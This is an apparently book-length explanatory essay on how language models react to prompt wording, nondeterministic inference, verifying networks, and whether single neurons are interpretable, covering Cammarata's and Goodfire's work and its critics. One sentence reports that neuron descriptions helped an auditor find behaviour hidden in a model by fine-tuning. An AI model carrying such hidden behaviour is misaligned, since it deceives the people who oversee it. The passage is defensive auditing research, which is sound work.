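*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 53 tasks while varying only the layout of the prompts, such as whether labels like "Passage" were in capitals and whether a colon or a line break followed them. The gap in performance between the best and worst layouts reached 76 percentage points on one task for LLaMA-2-13B. Gaps were usually much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points across ten random layouts per task. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the largest gap was 56 points and the median was 6.4.

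Larger models in the same family were still sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model had a higher average score than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts. The larger model scored 9.38 percent with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best.

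Those models are old by now. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They made typing errors, changed the spacing, put extra characters around the prompt, added irrelevant context, or had a language model paraphrase the question. Checks by people and a language model found that 99.8 percent of the sampled changes kept all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type:

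| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
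| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Romanou and colleagues say their results challenge the idea that scale solves the problem. The table partly supports them, since typos reduce GPT-5's performance as much as that of a model with 4 billion parameters. But the average drop for the larger Llama 3.1 model is half that for the smaller one, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest average drop of all. Sensitivity seems to fall as models improve, but unevenly and not to zero. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that reached a similar conclusion. The figures in the table exaggerate what a typical user would notice, because each is the worst result in its group.

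GPT-5 ran with minimal "thinking" in this test. Romanou and colleagues expect that it would do better with more, but that isn't certain. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean text with thinking on and off, but with thinking on, typing errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, more than for any other leading model in the test. The sample was small (n = 100), and GPT-6 Astra, the model that edited Qwen's weights, is newer than all of these models.

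### Large effects and unpredictable ones

The table shows a large average drop of 9 points from typos, but anyone would expect typos to make questions harder. A better test of premise 3 is whether people can predict which questions a change will affect and in which direction.

*Brittlebench* separates two reasons why a model's answers vary. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, let D stand for the question and P for the version of the prompt. Then

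Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the same question goes from right to wrong as the wording changes. Two models can both score 50 percent for these different reasons. If a model gets the same half of the questions right under every wording, its second term is zero. If it gets every question right under half of the wordings, its first term is zero. Romanou and colleagues found that the second term made up as much as half of the total for some models. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each prompt once and answers can also vary by chance.

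Knowing which prompt layout works well for one model doesn't help much in choosing one for another. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well layouts worked for different models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with a different layout. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can produce many versions of a prompt but can't tell which will work best.

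Some of this sensitivity comes from the grading. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models to prompts that asked for different output formats, and found that accuracy depended strongly on whether the grading program could read the answer. A model that gives the right answer but leaves out a bracket may get no marks, and a person who looked at the output could see why. This can't explain the main results of Sclar and colleagues, though, because they checked only whether the right option had the highest probability.

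*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a model's answers are more stable across wordings when the model gives them a high probability. So a person can often use a low probability to tell that an answer is likely to change, but not which wording will change it. For example, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

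### One different token

A language model's text can change even when the prompt doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reported giving a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always picked the most probable token, which should have removed any randomness, but the model produced 80 different texts.

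All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

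Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varies with how many users' requests the server processes together, because the program divides up its additions differently for batches of different sizes. The answer a user gets therefore depends on how busy the server is. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the varying order to the many parts of a graphics chip that work at the same time, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication on the same chip, the results were identical every time. When Thinking Machines rewrote the program to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a similar test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

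These errors are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model with 16-bit arithmetic. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. Once the program picks a different token, it adds that token to the text, so every later forward pass has a different input.

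The longer an answer is, the more likely two runs are to diverge. If, for illustration, one token in a thousand were so nearly tied with another that the choice between them flipped, two runs would agree for 1,000 tokens 37 percent of the time, and for 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. This helps explain why the problem is worse for models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model, with 7 billion parameters, on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Over 90 percent of its answers to MATH-500 problems diverged at some point with 16-bit numbers, compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers.

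But different text often leads to the same answer, so the content of a long answer may be predictable even when its exact words are not. "Queens, New York" and "New York City", for example, are both correct. Although nearly all of the 16-bit answers diverged, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 setups. On a harder set of competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points. That set has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, but the standard deviation still fell to zero with 32-bit numbers.

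### Proving that no input goes wrong

Testing can find inputs that a network gets wrong, but it can't show that there are none. Ruling them out requires a proof that covers every input in a region, such as a proof that no change of less than one step per pixel will alter the network's answer for a given image.

Limits on the output are sometimes easy to prove because no neuron switches on or off across the range of inputs. If both inputs of the nine-parameter network are within 0.1 of 0.25, their sum is between 0.3 and 0.7. For all such inputs, the first hidden neuron stays on and the second stays off, so the output equals the sum and stays in the same range.

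When neurons can switch on or off, a program may have to consider both cases for each one. Once it has set which neurons are on, the rest is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Barry used the same kind of problem to find small weight edits. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the number of combinations soon becomes the bottleneck.

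A cleverer method might avoid most of them, but probably not in every case. *Reluplex* (2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also make it possible to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, including logic puzzles for which no fast general method is known.

The nine-parameter network helps to show why. A typical puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Represent true by 1 and false by 0, and let each value be an input to a network. For this condition, add a hidden neuron that computes

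ReLU(c − a − b)

The value is 1 if the condition fails, which happens only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs could also take values in between, such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the puzzle. We can rule these out by feeding each input twice into a copy of the nine-parameter network. As an input t goes from 0 to 1, the copy's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it is 0 only when t is 0 or 1.

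The network's output is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. So anyone who can tell whether the network ever outputs zero for inputs between 0 and 1 can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Finding a solution may take a very long search, even though checking a proposed one takes a single forward pass.

This kind of difficulty affects computers too, so it has little to do with human limits. It can also arise in a network that isn't obscure. A person can understand every neuron in the puzzle network and still not know whether its output ever reaches zero, just as someone can know all the rules of a puzzle and be unable to solve it. If understanding a system meant being able to answer every question about it, there would be many simple systems that nobody understands.

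NP-completeness is also about the hardest cases. Reluplex, the program the paper introduces, first ignores the ReLU steps and works out limits on each neuron's sum. These limits often show that a neuron must be on, or must be off, throughout the region, so the program doesn't have to try both. Reluplex proved several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, built for a system that advises aircraft. It proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, likewise notes that in many cases the program can finish without trying both options for any neuron.

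Such a proof is a very strong form of prediction, but the program can show that the advice won't change even if nobody knows why the network gives it.

We also can't infer much about ordinary use from a failed proof. Inputs that break a network may exist in every small region yet almost never come up. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line, even though a randomly chosen point has zero probability of being rational. This roughly fits their results for a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel made it misclassify only 5 percent of images, while much smaller changes found by a targeted search made it misclassify every image.

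## What single neurons reveal

According to premise 4, the values in a network's hidden layers do not show what they stand for. The most direct way to check this is to pick a single neuron and find out what activates it.

### How to study a neuron

Suppose a person can run the nine-parameter network but hasn't seen its weights, and wants to know what the second hidden neuron does. On the four inputs of 0s and 1s, the neuron is active only for (1, 1), so a natural description is "both inputs are on". The person can test this description on a new input, such as (2, 0). It implies an activation of zero, because the second input is off, but the activation is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. A better description is "the inputs add up to more than 1", which also works for inputs such as (0.7, 0.7).

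Ablation, which means switching a part off to see what changes, shows what the neuron does. Holding its activation at zero raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs the same. So the neuron cancels the 2 that comes from the first neuron when both inputs are on.

Because nobody can try every input to a large network, researchers run it on a big collection of images or texts and keep the ones that activate a neuron most. For an image network, they can also start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise the neuron's activation. A person or a language model then proposes a description of the neuron, and the researchers check whether it predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs and whether ablating the neuron has the effect they expect. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compare this kind of work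 to learning how the individual gears of a clock fit together.

Neurons might be the wrong parts to look at, but Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation* why people start with them. Each layer takes its input from the neurons before it, so it is reasonable to guess that each neuron's value carries information that the next layer uses.

### Why neurons looked unreadable

InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, has a neuron that is active for the faces of cats and for the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and this one became the best-known example after Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In* (2020). Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.

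*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable step. The researchers suspected that the network had run out of neurons and was storing "car" as a pattern across neurons already used for something else. On this hypothesis, called superposition, the things that activate a neuron don't need to have anything in common.

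Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a test described in Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a person rated single neurons and patterns of neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, as Nick Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A zero meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron, which was the case for at least half of the neurons rated.

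Cammarata, by then at OpenAI, had started a project that automated the work. One language model described each neuron in another, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. By the most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable.

Anthropic's project counted a neuron as readable if a person could see a pattern in it, while OpenAI's required a machine to describe the pattern precisely enough to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron could fail either test because it responded to a jumble of things or because the person or machine interpreting it wasn't good enough, and a low score isn't enough to tell which.

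Other evidence from that year was more mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched seven language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features, such as properties of the text. Early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that seemed to specialise in one feature of the wider context. Still, the pessimistic view became standard, and Anthropic later stated as fact that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and instead trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find patterns that are easier to interpret.

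### The cat and the car again

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the famous examples had misled the field. According to a Chinese news article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all excite it. Round things, such as balls, round faces and wheels, lower its activation.

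The error came partly from the method. InceptionV1 was trained on a great many photographs of cats and dogs, and many of its neurons respond to whiskers and fur. A program that adjusts pixels to excite a neuron as much as possible therefore tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever else the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real images excite the neuron, and also looked for the images that lower its activation most.

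The fact that "V shape" fits both cats and cars is weak evidence, because anyone can invent a description that covers both after the fact. The neuron's drop in activity in response to wheels is better evidence, since we would expect it from a neuron for V shapes but hardly from a neuron for cars. The response to flames also helps, because someone who thought the neuron was for cats and cars would have had no reason to expect it.

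高 reports that the dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which includes many dogs and cars in photographs. Their signal goes to the parts of the network that recognise cars as well as to those that recognise dogs. If "car" were a hidden pattern across the dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to decode it, and Cammarata found no part that does. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit in *Zoom In* and that no one seems to have published a second.

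InceptionV1's last layer was hard to read, which Cammarata blames on its design as well as on poor tools. Changes that engineers made to help deep layers learn also made them easier to interpret. In a network with these changes but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. This result comes from a changed network, so it doesn't show that the original was "already clean". Cammarata makes a weaker claim about the original, that even its messiest neurons began by responding to one thing and spread to neighbouring things.

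To test what happens when a network has too few neurons, Cammarata shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. If such a shortage makes networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, these ten should have been hard to interpret. Cammarata reports that all ten were interpretable and covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten neurons from the original layer that each detected curves at a particular angle. Cammarata saw the same pattern in networks that differed in size by a factor of 300, where a small network has a neuron for cars and a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

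### One main job

The larger claim is about language models. Cammarata's team made preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B and estimated how many jobs each "pole" of a neuron has:

| Jobs | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. ReLU activations are never negative, but those in a model like Qwen can be. Each neuron there computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies a number by its sigmoid. It turns a gate of 2 into 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 if the other sum is 3 and about −5.3 if it is −3. The same neuron can therefore do one job when its activation is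 strongly positive and a different one when it is strongly negative. Counting the poles separately makes the neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would, but it also matches what the neurons do.

The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. One neuron in the model detects the Titanic, but it also activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the time. Counting only the strong activations gives this neuron one job instead of several related ones. Cammarata doesn't think the exact figure matters much and says it is there because early readers wanted a number.

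The first hidden neuron of the nine-parameter network has the same ambiguity. It is active for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a person could say that it responds to two things, the first input and the second input, or to one thing, the number of inputs that are on. The latter description is more useful because it also predicts the activation for (1, 1).

Most of the remaining mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious connection.

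This is a plausible way for mixtures to form, and it makes them less arbitrary, but they may still be hard to foresee. 高 describes an imaginary neuron for rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, then to round ones, to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who knew the starting point could list hundreds of other ways the neuron might have extended, and would still have to check which ones occurred. A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so "related" needs a test that doesn't depend on the reader's willingness to see a connection.

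### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran several tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose "experts" are blocks of neurons. Goodfire published the results in November 2026 in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

The first test measures how many neurons matter at once. For each forward pass, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call modest. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, cutting a model's parameters by a third would raise its loss by about as much. That law came from much older models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something.

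This result matters because descriptions of neurons tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. If the weak ones had most of the effect on the output, good descriptions of the strong ones would explain little. The result doesn't show that people can interpret the neurons, because a network could rely on only a few neurons at a time and each could still respond to a mix of unrelated things.

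Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons made a neuron active and which later neurons used its output. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far larger effects than the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. A neuron that is active in texts on different subjects can still have a single mode if the network handles those texts in the same way. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

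In the remaining tests, AI agents experimented on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. Using only that description, a separate model, the judge, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is much better than any result from 2023, but random text makes the test easy. The judge would do nearly as well if the Colorado neuron were described as a neuron for "American states", because random passages seldom mention any state. A harder test would require the judge to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

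If a neuron is rarely active, a description of it can pass this test easily and still be a poor guide to when the neuron is active in ordinary text. Suppose the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about any passage, whether or not the neuron is active in it. The judge would then pick out about 51 of the 1,000 passages, and the neuron would be strongly active in only one of them.

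In a stricter test, the judge predicted how active the neuron would be for each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the real activations with the judge's guesses. When the neuron was highly active, the guesses repaired 73 percent as much damage as the best possible replacement could. For instance, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the guesses would lower it by about 0.006.

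This test is the most convincing because a vague description would do badly on it. For example, the description "American states" would make the judge predict activity for Utah, and the wrong activations would probably make the model worse. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which someone who had misunderstood a neuron could hardly do except by luck.

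### What a neuron adds

All these descriptions start from what makes a neuron active, but an active neuron also affects the model by adding its own fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, as in the experiment with loops in Qwen. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these lists in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's Fellows Program.

One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, and an earlier automated description of the neuron didn't help explain the connection. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". The neuron is therefore polysemantic when judged by what activates it, even though it has one simple effect on the output.

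Cammarata mentions a similar mistake with the Titanic neuron. It seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used to evaluate it was based only on earlier words. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. The network's later layers therefore seldom receive an unexplained mixture from one neuron. The percentage counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have a single function. A neuron that adds only one concept may do so in response to many different subjects.

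They used the J-lens to turn a neuron's list of numbers into concepts. It averages the slopes that link the middle of a network to its later values over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens give very noisy slopes, which spoil the average, and describe an improved version that mostly ignores them. The 1 percent figure is only as reliable as the J-lens, because a misleading translation could hide a second concept or invent one.

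Some of their other tests depended less on translation. They moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that corrupting a single fact usually requires altering many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can recognise the pieces even when no single neuron stores the fact.

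Neurons may also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model by fine-tuning it. These results support the descriptions, because a detector based on a wrong description shouldn't work. The classifiers' better results suggest that labelled examples contain useful information that the chosen neurons miss.

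Other researchers had returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported that a language model's computation is as sparse when described with neurons as when described with features from sparse autoencoders. This outside work matters because Goodfire has a commercial interest in its own findings. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

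### More neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed went up. The same thing happened in every family of dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token):

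| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one minute per description, without breaks, a person would need about ten days to read what the active neurons stand for in one token of the smallest Gemma model, and 199 days for the largest. Doing the largest model's arithmetic at one operation a second would take far longer, 1,700 years. A percentage limit is a little stricter for large models because their loss is lower to begin with, but this is unlikely to account for the 20-fold increase.

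The figure of 92.2 percent also looks less impressive when all the active neurons are counted. In the model that Goodfire tested, one shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the other experts the model had chosen, or 7.8 percent. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons from the shared and chosen experts together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the limit.

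Neurons in mixture-of-experts models are also harder to interpret because these models sort tokens before any expert processes them. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code even if they would respond to anything. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the model's own sorting with a standard method for grouping similar data, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is, but nobody has yet done the same check there.

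Despite its title, the study doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim. It measures how many neurons a model needs, while the 90 percent figure is about how many functions each neuron has. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that figure.

### What the critics dispute

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026), praises Goodfire's work but points out that the results depend on the texts in the tests. One reason to study a model's insides is to anticipate what it will do in unusual situations, so the critic would like to see the same tests on gibberish, on prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This objection is strong, because "both inputs are on" described the second neuron perfectly until someone tried (2, 0). The critic also suggests judging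 an explanation by whether it tells people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

Experiments with people give less support to interpreting single neurons, at least in image networks. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin and colleagues conclude that features from a learned dictionary are a better foundation for interpretation than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that, in AlexNet, the directions in which activations vary most made better explanations than single neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1. "Readable" in these studies means that ordinary people can make sense of what they see, with no AI agent to run experiments for them. A neuron that only a team of agents can describe is readable in a weaker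 sense than one that a person can recognise.

Several researchers gave their views on the essay to MIT Technology Review in October, in an article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Some were enthusiastic, and one called it a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fair at the time, since the essay calls itself a working hypothesis, but is less fair now because the companion paper and Shone and Dunlap's experiments came out the following month.

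Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. His team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving particular safety problems and measuring whether their methods help, as he and seven colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). By that standard, a neuron with a clear description is useful only if it helps with such a problem better than simpler methods do. Shone and Dunlap's results on harmful text are mixed on this.

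Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. That figure is hard to check, because nobody has agreed on how to count a model's inner workings, but it can be true even if 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. For example, the nine-parameter network computes "exclusive or" with output weights of 1 and −2. With weights of 1 and −1, the same two hidden neurons would make it compute "at least one input is on". Someone could describe both neurons perfectly and not know which of these the network computes. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

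## Concepts spread over many neurons

Several neurons together can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose a layer has two neurons. French text raises the first neuron's activation by 2 and the second's by 1, while poetry raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. An activation of 2 in the first neuron could mean French prose, but an English poem would also produce it if the signs of poetry were twice as strong as usual. Anyone who studied this neuron alone would call it polysemantic. With both activations, a and b, there is no ambiguity:

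French = (2a − b)/3

poetry = (2b − a)/3

French prose produces activations of 2 and 1, so the formulas give 1 for French and 0 for poetry. A French poem produces activations of 3 and 3, so both formulas give 1.

### Features as directions

A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. French text moves the point in the direction (2, 1) and poetry moves it in the direction (1, 2), so researchers say the network represents these features as directions. The loop direction that Astra used to edit Qwen is another example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a famous example in which lists of numbers represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

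Directions suit the way networks compute because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs. With weights of 2/3 and −1/3, it could detect French in one step.

Some of the individual values in a network have no particular reason to correspond to concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate the whole space of values that a transformer carries from layer to layer, then undo the rotation in the weights that use those values. This would change the individual values without changing any of the outputs. Hidden neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. That makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

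### Three features in two dimensions

On the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying the point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the point is at (1, 0). The reading for the first feature is then 1, and the readings for the other two are −0.5, although neither is present. This false signal, called interference, equals the cosine of the angle between the first feature's direction and the absent feature's direction. ReLU removes it here because it is negative.

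| Features present | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time and fails when features coincide. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

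3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and ignore the third. Its best constant guess for the third feature is p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). This equals the error from sharing when p is 1/3. Sharing is worse when each feature is present half the time, but its error is about 65 times smaller when each is present 1 percent of the time.

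Without ReLU, the average error from sharing would be 1.5p + 1.5p², which is always more than p(1 − p). Superposition therefore needs both rare features and a nonlinear step.

### Room for many more

Two features don't interfere at all if their directions are perpendicular, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. It has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard argument using random directions shows that at least

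e^(dε²/4)

directions fit if the cosine between any two may be anything from −ε to ε. Kimi K3 carries 7,168 numbers from layer to layer. With ε = 0.1, which keeps every pair within 6 degrees of perpendicular, that is room for about 60 million directions.

The network can't use all its features at once, because small amounts of interference add up. If k features are present and their directions are random in d dimensions, the interference in each reading is typically about √(k/d) times the signal. For 100 features in 7,168 dimensions, that is 0.12, so a feature that is present still stands out. With 7,168 features present, the interference would be as large as the signal.

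### Does training find this arrangement?

Elhage and colleagues tested this with very small networks. Each one had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The researchers invented the data, so they could choose how often each feature was zero and how much errors on it counted. With five features and two dimensions, the networks changed strategy as the features became rarer:

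| How often each feature is zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, each with its own dimension |
| 80% of the time | Four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored about two features per dimension over a wide range of feature rarity, because opposite pairs were so effective. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

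So training can produce superposition that nobody designed. But the researchers built the data from many independent, rare features, and the networks only had to reproduce them. Real networks also have to learn which features are useful, and nobody knows how many are. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata's ten-neuron layer in InceptionV1 also didn't pack unrelated features together.

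A network with fewer dimensions than features may not store every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of toy network and describes a partial state, in which some features overlap and the network drops others.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The layer for French and poetry has two features and two neurons, enough for each feature to have its own neuron, but both neurons respond to both features.

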